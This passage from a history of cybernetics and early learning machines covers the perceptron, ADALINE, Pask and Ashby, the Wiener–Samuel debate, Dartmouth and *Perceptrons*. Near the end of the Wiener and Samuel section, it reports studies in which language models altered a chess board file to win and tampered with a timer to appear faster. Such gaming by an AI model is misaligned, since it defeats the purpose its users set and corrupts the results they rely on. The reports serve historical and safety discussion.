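Murray reduced false alarms in two ways. He showed the machine each shape in four positions and combined the responses, which cut false alarms for the X-shaped cross from 27 per cent to 3 per cent. He also trained the machine on some of the shapes it should ignore. With both methods together, it found the cross in all six tests and gave no false alarms in 30. But when a second shape or texture overlapped the cross, the extra training cut detection from 97 per cent to 60 per cent. Murray thought that repeated rounds of training might solve this, but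 had not yet shown it.

These pictures were far easier than real photographs. With 400 black-or-white points, an ordinary aerial photograph would have become what Murray called "an unintelligible hodgepodge of black spots". The researchers therefore traced the ships and aircraft and filled in the outlines to make solid silhouettes. Clutter could still make the machine fail. It recognised a regular lattice of dots, like an oil-tank farm seen from above, in all 20 tests, but in only four out of 20 when hatched lines covered the dots.

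The Mark I also had nothing like the mechanism Pitts and McCulloch had proposed for recognising a chord in any key. A cross on the left of the grid lit different photocells from a cross on the right, so the trainer had to show the machine crosses in many positions. The Mark I's successes are good evidence that a net with partly random wiring can learn from examples, but weaker evidence that brains recognise shapes this way.

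### ADALINE and the memistor

Bernard Widrow, an engineer at Stanford University, and his student Ted Hoff built a simpler learning machine, with no layer of random units and a different learning rule. *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) describes the machine, called ADALINE for "adaptive linear", as about the size of a lunch pail. The operator set a pattern on a grid of 16 switches, each of which supplied +1 or −1. The machine multiplied each signal by an adjustable gain, added the results and a constant, and showed the sum on a meter. In the first version, the operator applied the threshold by reading the meter and deciding which class the needle indicated.

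The perceptron rule uses only the final response, which is either right or wrong. Widrow and Hoff measured the error before the threshold, as the difference between the wanted output, +1 or −1, and the actual sum. With *n* inputs and one constant, the rule is

new gain = old gain + error × input ÷ (*n* + 1).

All the gains change by the same amount, some up and some down, and together they reduce the error on that pattern to zero. The first round of the OR task, with "off" as −1 and all the gains starting at zero, goes as follows:

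| Pattern | Wanted | Sum | Error | New gains (first input, second input, constant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.33, 0.33, −0.33 |
| off, on | +1 | −0.33 | 1.33 | −0.11, 0.78, 0.11 |
| on, off | +1 | −0.78 | 1.78 | 0.48, 0.19, 0.70 |
| on, on | +1 | 1.37 | −0.37 | 0.36, 0.06, 0.58 |

In the last row the sum has the right sign, so a perceptron would not change its weights. ADALINE lowers its gains because 1.37 is above the target of 1. Corrections that remove the whole error, like these, keep undoing one another, but if each correction removes only a small part of the error, all three gains approach 0.5. The four sums are then about −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, all with the right sign.

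Widrow and Hoff minimised the average squared error, as Wiener had done with his anti-aircraft predictor, and the measure had some of the same faults. It penalises a sum for being too far on the correct side of the threshold, so ADALINE can settle on weights that misclassify a pattern even when other weights would classify every pattern correctly. ADALINE does better than the perceptron rule when no weights classify every pattern correctly, as with noisy patterns, because small corrections keep it close to a good compromise while the perceptron rule keeps changing the weights indefinitely.

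To test this, Widrow and Hoff made 100 crude letters on a grid of nine squares, with random errors in a tenth of the squares, for ADALINE to sort into two classes. After long training on all 100 letters, the machine still made 12 mistakes with the best gains they could find. They then trained it from scratch four times, on only ten letters each time, and it made 25, 19, 20 and 28 mistakes on the full set. The average was 23, close to the 24 they had predicted from their theory. They also derived a practical rule that the machine should be trained on five times as many patterns as it has inputs to keep the extra mistakes to about a fifth of the minimum.

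They also suggested using ADALINE to improve von Neumann's majority vote among unreliable machines. Two bad machines out of three can outvote the good one, but an adaptive vote-taker could learn from test cases to give the good machine more weight.

In June 1960 an operator had to turn all 17 knobs by hand after every pattern. Widrow and Hoff were trying to store the gains in magnetic cores, but Widrow soon turned to chemistry. Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* dates the report on his "memistor" to October 1960. Mind Matters (2026) describes an early form as a thin pencil lead in an electroplating solution. Current in one direction deposited metal on the lead, which lowered its resistance, and current in the other direction stripped the metal off. The resistance stayed roughly the same when the current stopped. A memistor did the same job as a motor and potentiometer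 in the Mark I, with no moving parts.

### Pask's metal threads

In the Mark I and ADALINE, the designers decided in advance what the machine could sense. Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician who had started building machines as a Cambridge undergraduate, wanted a device that would grow its own sensors. The most striking claim about his work is that such a device grew an ear, and a later talk on it was titled *To Grow An Ear*.

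Pask placed electrodes in a dish of metal salt solution, usually ferrous sulphate, and passed currents between them. Threads of iron grew from the electrodes. A thread conducts electricity better than the liquid, so each new thread changed the currents in the dish and therefore where the next threads would grow. The acid solution dissolved threads that carried too little current. As threads grew and dissolved, the connections in the dish kept changing, without a plugboard or a fixed number of parts.

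When the dish's electrical behaviour came closer to what the trainer wanted, the trainer rewarded it with more current, which let the existing threads survive and grow. To make an "ear", Pask exposed the dish to sound and rewarded it when its electrical output changed in response. He told a symposium at the National Physical Laboratory in 1958 that training took about half a day, and that the device could then distinguish a tone of about 50 cycles a second from one of about 100. He said the sensitive part was a gap in the threads, where fine fibres vibrated with the sound.

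*To Grow An Ear* (1995), Peter Cariani's summary of his talk, credits Pask's device with evolving the ability to detect and discriminate sounds from nothing. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* treats the ear as one of Pask's three notable early machines. The original evidence is very thin, consisting mainly of Pask's own brief descriptions, with no full record of trials, failures or scores. Later experimenters have grown metal threads between electrodes in copper sulphate within minutes, which confirms the chemistry but not that the device could detect sounds.

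A loose metal contact can act as a crude microphone, so it is quite plausible that some dishes responded to sound. It is harder to show that the rewards produced the response. An experimenter would have to grow a second set of dishes with the same amount of extra current, given at random times, and show that they responded less. Nobody seems to have reported such a comparison. If Pask's claim is true, his device developed a response to sound, which the Mark I could not have done however its weights were adjusted.

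### Beer's ponds

Stafford Beer, a friend of Pask's who ran operational research at a British steel company, hoped to use a pond to control a factory instead of building a controller. A pond already keeps itself in balance through the interactions of a huge number of organisms. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller needs many possible responses, and Beer thought a pond might have enough. The difficulty was connecting the two so that changes in the factory would disturb the pond and the pond's return to balance would adjust the factory.

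In the late 1950s and early 1960s Beer tried *Euglena*, a single-celled organism that responds to light, and water fleas that had swallowed iron filings, which he hoped to influence with magnets. The cells tended to become inactive, and the filings ended up in the water. Beer never got a pond to run a factory. Even with better equipment, the ecosystem might have returned to balance in a way that kept the pond alive but ruined the factory.

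### A trainer's signal or the machine's own actions

Rosenblatt wrote that a perceptron is always studied as part of a "closed experimental system" that includes an environment and an experimenter. In the Mark I, however, only the experimenter closed the loop, because the machine's response did not change which slide came next. The trainer could even be automatic. A hole punched in each slide let light fall on a reserved photocell, which set the response units to the right answer. Widrow and Hoff described a similar split between a "worker", which produces the output, and a "boss", which adjusts the worker.

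The homeostat had no outside trainer, because the effects of its own output determined when its switches stepped. In SNARC, a turn in the maze changed what the simulated rat met next, but a person or an outside circuit controlled when it was rewarded. Pask's Musicolour, a light show that responded to live music, also received feedback through its surroundings, because the lights could influence what the musician played next.

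A trainer's signal can contain far more information than the signal from the homeostat's relay, which showed only that something had gone wrong. ADALINE received the size and direction of its error after every pattern, which is why a few dozen patterns were often enough to train it. But a trainer must know the right answer to supply the error, and for much of what an animal does, such as keeping its balance on rough ground, nobody can list the right muscle movements in advance.

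Mistakes also have different consequences in the two arrangements. Getting one slide wrong doesn't make the next slide harder for a classifier, but when a machine steering a ship makes a small error, the ship drifts, and the machine's next input is a view from the wrong course. If the machine had been trained only on examples from well-steered voyages, it would have had no practice at returning to course.

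## Whether a machine can organise itself or exceed its designer, 1952–1964

A trainer who knows the right answers can teach a machine to give them, but it is less obvious how the machine could do better than the trainer. From 1952 Ashby tried to show how a machine could surpass its designer, although many people held that a machine can produce only what its designer put into it. By 1960 cyberneticians were also arguing about whether a machine could organise itself, and whether people could keep control of one that learned.

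### Outplaying the designer

Ashby took chess as his example in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952). A machine that followed its designer's strategy and merely calculated faster would prove little. The harder question is whether it could acquire a better strategy than anyone had given it. Ashby's case that it could has three steps:

1. A source of random variation, such as electrical noise, will in time produce any strategy the machine can represent, including ones its designer never thought of.
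2. The designer can supply a test of success without knowing how to succeed, since anyone who knows the rules can see who has won.
3. If the machine keeps the variations that win and drops those that lose, it can end up with a better strategy than the designer's.

Natural selection works the same way, and it produced eyes without any knowledge of optics. The index to Ashby's journal on ashby.info lists evolution and chess together as examples of an "information amplifier".

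This answers the old objection, because the winning strategy comes from the noise and the results of the games, so the designer need not have known it. But it doesn't show that the machine would find the strategy in a reasonable time. A blind search for a complete strategy would take hopelessly long, as would a large homeostat's search for the right settings.

The search is much shorter if the machine can keep small improvements, which is the condition Ashby had found for adapting a thousand variables. Testing each change is still slow. If a change raises the chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent, and there are no draws, the machine must play about 400 games before the difference is twice the standard error. A quicker test may reject good moves. Ashby noted in his journal that eliminating wrong moves at chess "may eliminate too much". For example, a rule against ever losing the queen would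 also rule out a sacrifice that wins the game.

The first good evidence that a machine could outplay its designer came from checkers (draughts). Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned the game, and Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) explained how such programs worked. The machine scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stopped playing and used the record of past games to look for the weights that best separated wins from losses.

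Suppose a piece is worth 3 points and each extra square of mobility is worth 1. A capture that loses two squares of mobility scores 1, and a quiet move that gains two squares scores 2, so the machine makes the quiet move. If past games show that a piece should be worth 5, the capture scores 3 and the machine takes the piece.

According to Wiener, the checkers machines could clearly beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. They remained clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy throughout. The result supports Ashby's conclusion more than his method, because the programmer had chosen the factors and the machine adjusted their weights based on its record. That is a far narrower search than waiting for noise to produce a strategy.

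### The intelligence amplifier

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby extended the idea from games to any problem. Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* reported his comparison of such an amplifier to a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the driver's muscle power. It also quoted his remark that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers". On this view, the hard part of solving a problem is selecting the answer from everything else, and Ashby treated intelligence as the power to select well.

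A person can select among possibilities by choosing a test and letting a machine apply it. Picking one possibility out of about a million takes 20 yes-or-no decisions. If the person can specify the test in ten decisions, the machine has doubled the amount of selection. The extra selection comes from the machine's trials, as a bulldozer's extra force comes from its fuel.

How much an amplifier helps depends on how long each trial takes and how much harm it can do. A machine searching for two prime numbers that multiply to a given large number can check each guess with one multiplication. In Ashby's own example, people would state the conditions they wanted in an economy, such as low unemployment, and a machine would search for a way to meet them. A trial on a real economy might take years and do lasting harm. A simulated economy would allow millions of trials, but the machine would then select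 whatever worked in the simulation, which might not work in the real economy.

Trials that take little effort are not enough either if the machine has no way to narrow the search. Ashby's account of his amplifier correctly described how a person could obtain an answer they could not have found unaided. But it did not explain how to generate candidates worth testing, which takes most of the effort in a hard problem.

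### Order from the environment

Several conferences addressed self-organisation, including one in Chicago in May 1959 and one at Allerton House in Illinois, whose proceedings appeared in 1962. Ashby, Beer, McCulloch, Pask and Rosenblatt attended the Allerton meeting. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who ran the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois until it closed in the 1970s, organised it.

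Ashby used the term "self-organizing system" in a 1947 paper, which Shalizi's *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* identifies as its first sustained use in print. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* instead traces the term to a 1954 paper by Farley and Clark of Lincoln Laboratory, who meant a system that changes its basic structure according to its experience and environment.

At the Chicago conference, von Foerster offered a proof that self-organising systems do not exist. The talk appeared in 1960, and a collection of his essays, von Foerster (2003), reprints it. The proof relies on entropy, which measures disorder and cannot fall in a region that is sealed off from everything else:

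1. Draw a sealed boundary around a system and its surroundings. If the system becomes more orderly, its surroundings must lose at least as much order as it gains.
2. Draw the boundary around the system alone. Its entropy cannot now fall, so it cannot become more orderly.
3. Someone may reply that the boundary should enclose only the part of the system where order increased. But the same argument applies to that part, and to any smaller part.

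Von Foerster kept using the term "self-organising system", but only for a system that is in constant contact with its environment and "eats energy and order" from it.

The physics is right, but it applies equally to a refrigerator, which freezes water by releasing heat into the kitchen. It explains why a brain in a sealed box would run down, but not why a brain acquires one organisation rather than another, or what a machine will learn once it has power.

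To measure order, von Foerster borrowed Shannon's "redundancy":

*R* = 1 − *H* / *H*max.

Here *H* is the uncertainty about the system's state, and *H*max is the most uncertainty that its parts would allow. *R* is 0 in complete disorder and 1 in perfect order. A system organises itself if *R* increases, which can happen in two ways:

| | *H* | *H*max | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
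| The parts come to constrain one another | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.5 |
| The system gains parts, but its uncertainty stays the same | 2 bits | 4 bits | 0.5 |

Von Foerster admitted that growth seems too easy a way to qualify as self-organising, since a bucket might qualify whenever someone poured in sand. He replied that *H* must stay constant, so each new grain would have to arrive already in line with the others. Ashby took a stricter view in a 1961 handout, reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*. He argued that *H*max can increase only if someone redefines the system, and that only a fall in *H* should count. His version avoids comparing two different systems, but it makes the measure less useful for an embryo, whose brain gains cells as it becomes organised.

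### Order from noise

Von Foerster's best-known idea was that a system can also use disorder. He imagined a box of light cubes with a magnet on each face, floating among tiny glass pebbles while someone shakes the box. If every face has its north pole outwards, the cubes repel one another and no order appears. If half of the cubes have one face with its south pole outwards, almost all the cubes pair up. According to his formula, *R* rises from 0 to

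1 / log₂(*en*),

where *e* is about 2.718 and *n* is the number of cubes per unit of volume. That gives about 0.21 for ten cubes and 0.12 for a hundred, and von Foerster agreed that this was unimpressive.

He then gave each cube three north faces that meet at one corner and three south faces that meet at the opposite corner. He predicted that these cubes, when shaken, would join into an elaborate structure that could pass for surrealist sculpture. Pask drew the "before" and "after" pictures, but this was a thought experiment, so they are not evidence that the cubes would form that structure.

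Von Foerster called the principle "order from noise", because the shaking favours no particular arrangement. The name overstates the role of the noise, since shaking brings the cubes together in many ways and the magnets determine which contacts last. Someone had to magnetise the faces, and von Foerster attributed the result to the "intrinsic structural properties" of the parts. The scheme therefore resembles Ashby's chess-player, with shaking as the source of variation and magnetic attraction as the test. Von Foerster compared the useful part of the noise to a genetic mutation.

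Noise can also help a system, magnetic or not, escape a bad state. In the discussion after the talk, von Foerster said that a system that freezes into one state may be stuck in the wrong one. Engineers later used this idea in simulated annealing, a search method that makes many random changes for the worse at first and gradually fewer.

### Ashby's argument that no machine organises itself

Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, reached a conclusion similar to von Foerster's without using entropy. He had no quarrel with the word "self-organising" for separate parts that become connected. His target was the belief that a machine could change, entirely by itself, from a bad way of behaving to a good one. Shalizi sets out the argument, which runs as follows:

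1. A machine's organisation is the rule that determines its next state from its present one.
2. To organise itself, the machine would have to change this rule.
3. If the change depends on the machine's own state, the machine has been following one longer rule all along, which prescribes one thing in some states and something else in others. That rule has not changed.
4. If the change depends on an outside input, the machine has not organised itself.
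5. If the source of the input counts as part of the machine, step 3 applies again.

The homeostat shows what Ashby meant. Someone who watches only the magnets will see their rule of movement change whenever a switch steps, but the magnets and switches together form a single machine whose rule never changes. *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes Ashby as writing that a machine S can appear self-organising only when it is coupled to another machine, and that S may then be self-organising as a part of the larger whole the two form.

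The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on its first premise. If organisation means the complete rule, no brain organises itself either, because its cells obey the same physical laws before and after it learns. Shalizi doubts that most people mean this by the term. People who say that a brain has reorganised itself usually mean that its connections or habits have changed, and Ashby's proof allows for that. It rules out an inner power of improvement that needs no mechanism and no source of change.

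Ashby and von Foerster found that the answer depended on where they drew the boundary of the system. In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Gershenson and Heylighen later showed that it also depends on how finely an observer describes the system. The same system can appear to be organising itself at one level of detail and disorganising at another.

Ashby also held that no organisation is good in itself. A frog's visual system helps it catch live flies, but the frog would starve among dead ones. The settings that the homeostat found while a glass fibre joined two of its magnets did not work without the fibre. Whether a machine has become better organised therefore depends on the purpose and the surroundings.

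The 1962 paper combines scepticism with Ashby's claim that every isolated, determinate system with unchanging laws will develop "organisms" adapted to their environments. His reasoning, quoted on Principia Cybernetica Web, was that most states of a system are not equilibria, so a system that settles has gone from many possible states to a few. If a machine has 1,000 possible states and settles into one of ten, it has narrowed the possibilities a hundredfold. Ashby concluded that every machine selects among its states as it moves to equilibrium.

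Shalizi points out that some deterministic systems never settle. Certain chaotic systems that lose no energy pass through nearly all the states available to them. Even when a system settles, the result may not be interesting. A run-down clock is in equilibrium, and so is a dead animal. Ashby allowed for this by saying that the life and intelligence that evolve may be of "zero degree", but that makes his claim very weak. A stable machine is skilled only if the states that last are ones in which it does something well, which the designer's test ensured in the chess-player.

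### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener turned Ashby's hopeful conclusion into a warning in a 1960 article in *Science*, adapted from a lecture he gave in December 1959. He rejected the belief that machines cannot be original, partly because it encouraged people to assume that they could always intervene. He accepted that people may be able to understand any machine they build, given time, but argued that they may not understand what it did until long after it has finished.

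Wiener treated human supervision as a feedback loop, which fails if information arrives too late. He compared the supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand because he gets no signal from them about his body's position. An off switch doesn't help someone who doesn't know when to press it. A machine that acts a thousand times a second will have acted a thousand times before a supervisor who takes one second to react can correct it.

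Wiener also worried that a machine might be given the wrong purpose. If a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, its owner may go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points but destroy the country it was meant to defend, if the scoring did not match what the country wanted. Wiener wrote that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

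Samuel replied in *Science* that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, according to extracts on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. It has no will, and except when it malfunctions, it produces only what someone has put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are those the programmer specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

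Samuel's reply answers well the fear that a machine will develop desires from nowhere. It also exposes a weakness in Wiener's article, which compared machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, but gave no reason why a better checkers player should resent its programmer. Samuel did not, however, answer the example of the factory, which can ruin its owner without any will of its own, just by doing exactly what its program specifies. His "subsidiary intentions" make this problem easier to see, because a programmer who specifies only the goal of winning has not considered every intermediate goal that the machine may derive from it.

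Samuel's own program is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing comes out of a machine unless someone puts it in. Samuel supplied the factors and the learning procedure, but the skill to beat him came from combining them with a record of games.

Neither Wiener nor Samuel changed his mind. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener warned against leaving decisions to a machine "of which we must ask the right questions in advance" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2019). In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Samuel was commenting on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had been much calmer and had blamed the danger on "our own stupidities and shortcomings", a view close to Samuel's own in 1960.

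Learning systems of 2025 partly support both Samuel and Wiener. People supplied their goals and training, as Samuel said, but the systems can pursue a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose, as Wiener said. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win against a strong chess program, and some altered the file that recorded the pieces' positions instead of winning by legal moves. The research group METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that a model asked to speed up a program had tampered with the timer.

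## How programmed computers displaced cybernetic machines, 1955–1976

Unlike the homeostat, the tortoises and the Mark I, Samuel's checkers player was a program on a general-purpose computer, so Samuel could change its design without rewiring anything. Over the next twenty years, work on such programs attracted most of the American money for intelligent machines, while the cyberneticians lost their sponsors and much of their standing.

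### Dartmouth

In August 1955 four Americans proposed a summer study at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They were Minsky, Shannon, the young Dartmouth mathematician John McCarthy, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped to design IBM's 701 computer. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), they asked for ten men to work for two months, based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it.

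Much of the proposal would have suited a cybernetics conference. One of its seven topics was "neuron nets", with credit to Pitts and McCulloch, and another was the idea that creative thinking needs some guided randomness. McCarthy listed the relation of a brain model to its environment among his own interests. But the proposal began with computers, and none of its topics was feedback. If a machine can do a job, the proposal said, a programmer can make a computer simulate the machine, as Turing had told Ashby in 1946. It said the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

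McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the group asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and received $7,500. The money arrived in December, when most of the people they wanted already had plans for the summer. Some never came, and most of the others came briefly and at different times.

Several cyberneticians did attend the workshop in the summer of 1956. *Intelligence is not Artificial*, an online history, lists McCulloch, Ashby and Bigelow among the visitors and notes that Wiener was absent. It explains his absence by describing the workshop as a reaction against cybernetics, driven mainly by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. That is doubtful, because Newell and Simon did not write the proposal and kept calling their work "complex information processing" for some years. Kline, a Cornell historian who studied the meeting's origins in unpublished archives, describes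 the relationship between cybernetics, automata theory and artificial intelligence (AI) as complex, which fits the mixed proposal better.

According to McCarthy, only two groups brought results from working programs. Samuel had his checkers player, and Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw had the Logic Theory Machine, which proved theorems in formal logic. It worked backwards from a theorem, looking for simpler formulas that implied it, until it reached one already proved. This early example of symbolic AI used rules to transform expressions and needed no sensors, motors or surroundings.

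The Dartmouth summer produced little joint work, but it gave the subject a name and a public aim. In spring 1958, McCarthy and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that they wanted to start an AI laboratory, and he was enthusiastic. McCarthy thought that without Dartmouth, Wiesner might have given them a blank stare.

McCarthy explained the name "artificial intelligence" twice, both times about thirty years afterwards. In his 1987 recollections he connected it with *Automata Studies*, a collection of papers that he and Shannon had edited. Shannon had wanted a modest title, and McCarthy found many of the submissions pedestrian, so for the summer study he decided to "nail the flag to the mast". In a review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that one reason for the name was to "escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought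 cybernetics' concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

These accounts are compatible, since McCarthy said the wish to avoid cybernetics was only one of his reasons. But both were recalled years later, and the published text of the proposal does not mention Wiener. In his review, McCarthy described the difference in method, writing that von Neumann, Wiener, McCulloch, Ashby and MacKay had not seen programming, rather than building machines, as the key to intelligence. Turing had argued for programming in a 1950 paper, but when McCarthy asked a panel of pioneers around 1979 whether they had read it early in their work, they said they had not.

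### Minsky's case against blind search

Minsky had built a learning machine himself, so he knew the difficulties he was criticizing. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), he began by noting that a machine can solve any problem with a checkable answer by trying every possibility, but that this is useless in practice. Chess has about 10¹²⁰ lines of play, too many for faster hardware to search even if every particle in the galaxy worked as part of one computer.

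The usual remedy was "hill-climbing". The machine changes each setting slightly, finds which changes improve the result, moves in that direction and repeats. Minsky thought this a fundamental technique, because the number of trials needed to find the right direction grows only in proportion to the number of settings. Its well-known weakness is that the machine may stop on a small peak and miss a higher one. He thought hard problems posed a worse difficulty, which he called the "mesa phenomenon". Most small changes make no difference and a few make an enormous one, so the machine wanders over flat ground without any sign of which direction to take.

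A thief can open a lock with six ten-position dials in at most 54 moves if each dial clicks when it is right, but must try about half a million combinations on average if the lock gives no sign until all six are right. Ashby had made a similar calculation for systems of a thousand variables and concluded that a machine must keep its partial successes. Minsky argued that many hard problems have no visible partial successes.

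Learning from success has the same weakness. A chess game ends in a single win, loss or draw, but the player may have made a million internal decisions along the way. Dividing the credit equally among them works only if the decisions are nearly independent, and Minsky said a machine that makes such decisions is correspondingly weak at solving problems. It seemed to him that many people working on self-organising systems and random neural nets did not feel the urgency of this problem.

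Minsky wanted machines to recognise what kind of problem they faced, choose a suitable method and divide the problem into parts. Dividing a problem can greatly reduce the search. A proof of 20 steps with ten choices at each step, for example, has 10²⁰ possible paths. If the machine can guess four equally spaced intermediate results, it has five searches of 10,000 paths each, or 50,000 paths in all.

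Minsky praised Ashby's discussion of search but dismissed ultrastability as little more than "the property of a machine to search until something stops it". This is slightly unfair, because a homeostat stops when its essential variables return to safe limits, which means it has adapted. Minsky was right, however, that ultrastability does not help a machine choose its next trial. But his examples came from games and proofs, where one wrong symbol can ruin everything. His argument is much weaker against machines built for tasks like keeping a body upright or steering towards a lamp, where a small improvement often produces a visible benefit.

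The symbolic researchers made progress, but they had to supply the knowledge themselves. Minsky wrote in 1968 that they had agreed to "set aside the problem of acquiring knowledge" until they better understood how to represent and use it. For Ashby and Rosenblatt, acquiring it had been the main problem. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes this passage alongside the introduction to *Computers and Thought* (1963), the leading early collection on AI. The collection's editors, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, left out neural networks because they found progress in "neural cybernetics" "barely discernible".

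### *Perceptrons*

The best-known attack on neural networks was *Perceptrons* (1969), by Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had studied children's learning with Jean Piaget in Geneva. They began work on it in about 1963. Minsky and Rosenblatt had attended the same high school in the Bronx, and people remembered their quarrels at conferences as entertaining to watch. Papert later admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that he and Minsky thought money and effort were being wasted on neural networks.

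The standard illustration of the book's argument is the logical operation XOR, or "exclusive or". The output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single unit gives its inputs the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and switches on when the total exceeds a threshold θ. It would have to meet four conditions:

| Inputs | Wanted output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > θ |
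| 0, 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so the sum exceeds θ and the fourth condition fails. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no training procedure can find them.

One more unit solves the problem. Let a "hidden" unit, placed between the inputs and the output, switch on only when both inputs are on. Give the inputs a weight of 1 each, the hidden unit a weight of −2, and the output unit a threshold of 0.5:

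| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Rosenblatt's Mark I already had a middle layer of randomly wired association units, so XOR alone was not an obstacle. An association unit wired to both inputs could serve as the hidden unit. Minsky and Papert therefore asked the harder question of how much of the picture a single association unit must take as input. They defined the perceptron's "order" as the largest number of points that any of its association units takes as input.

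Their clearest result concerns parity, the task of deciding whether the number of lit points is odd. XOR is parity with two points. The proof for *N* points runs as follows:

1. Suppose a perceptron of order *k* computes parity. Rearranging the lit points does not change whether their number is odd, so averaging the perceptron's totals over every rearrangement gives a total that still falls on the right side of the threshold.
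2. This average depends only on *m*, the number of lit points, and it is a polynomial in *m* of degree *k* or less.
3. As *m* goes from 0 to *N*, the average must move from one side of the threshold to the other at every step, which makes *N* crossings.
4. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a level at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *N*.

At least one association unit must therefore receive input from the whole picture, but in the Mark I each unit could receive at most 40 connections from the 400 photocells. The first step of the argument uses the same averaging as Pitts and McCulloch's 1947 theory.

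A second result concerned connectedness, the task of deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert imagined a long figure in two pieces, and association units that each receive input from only a small area, so that none covers both ends. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces. The units at each end must therefore raise the total enough to signal "connected" when only that end changes. As in the XOR case, this leads to a contradiction, because when both ends change the total is higher still and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

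An ordinary program does both tasks easily. To test connectedness, it finds a black square, marks every black square it can reach from there, erases the marked squares, and checks whether any black squares remain. But people cannot do this at a glance either. They have to follow a tight spiral with the eye to discover whether it is one line or two. This failure therefore matters less for a machine meant to copy the brain than for one meant to read aerial photographs.

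Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about deeper networks with several trainable layers. They offered only an "intuitive judgment" that extending the perceptron in this way would be "sterile". Researchers had known since at least 1961 that hidden units could overcome some of the limits, but they had no reliable way to train them until the revival of neural networks in the 1980s. The theorems also covered only nets without loops. A net with loops can compute parity by scanning the picture point by point and remembering only whether the count so far is odd. The homeostat and the tortoises, which worked by loops through their surroundings, were outside the book's subject.

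The decline began before *Perceptrons* was published. By the mid-1960s, according to Olazaran, Widrow's group at Stanford had moved to adaptive signal processing because it could not train multilayer networks. A neural-network group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute had turned to Shakey, a robot that used symbolic reasoning. Rosenblatt continued his work in increasing isolation and died in a boating accident in 1971.

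### The money

Both sides relied largely on military funding. The Office of Naval Research paid for Rosenblatt's perceptron, and Minsky's 1961 paper acknowledges support from the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. The exception was Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who announced in January 1947 that he would do no more work that might help the military. He was therefore not available to raise funds for the field from its most likely patron.

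The balance shifted toward programmed computers with the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Defense Department created in 1958. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had argued that the armed forces were building large command systems without supporting the science behind them, and ARPA gave him an office and a budget to support it. McCarthy thought AI would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and engineers. In 1963 ARPA gave MIT about $2 million to start Project MAC, a computing programme that included Minsky's AI group. The sociologist James Fleck, quoted by Olazaran, estimated that ARPA alone supplied about 75 per cent of American AI funding for the ten years from 1964.

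ARPA concentrated this money in a few centres, and computers were so expensive that other groups could hardly compete. The neural-network group at the Stanford Research Institute did not get a computer for its simulations until 1964, late in its project.

Von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory depended on many smaller grants. It opened in 1958 with Air Force money, according to the University of Illinois' *Heinz von Foerster*, and *Von Foerster made Illinois a cybernetics "nerve center"* counts 25 grants over its lifetime. The laboratory came closest to giving cybernetics a permanent home. Müller (2000) begins *A Brief History of the BCL* by advising historians of the laboratory to start with the Macy conferences. Ashby joined the Illinois faculty after von Foerster arranged an offer in 1960 and stayed until he retired in 1970, according to the University of Illinois Archives' *W.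 Ross Ashby*.

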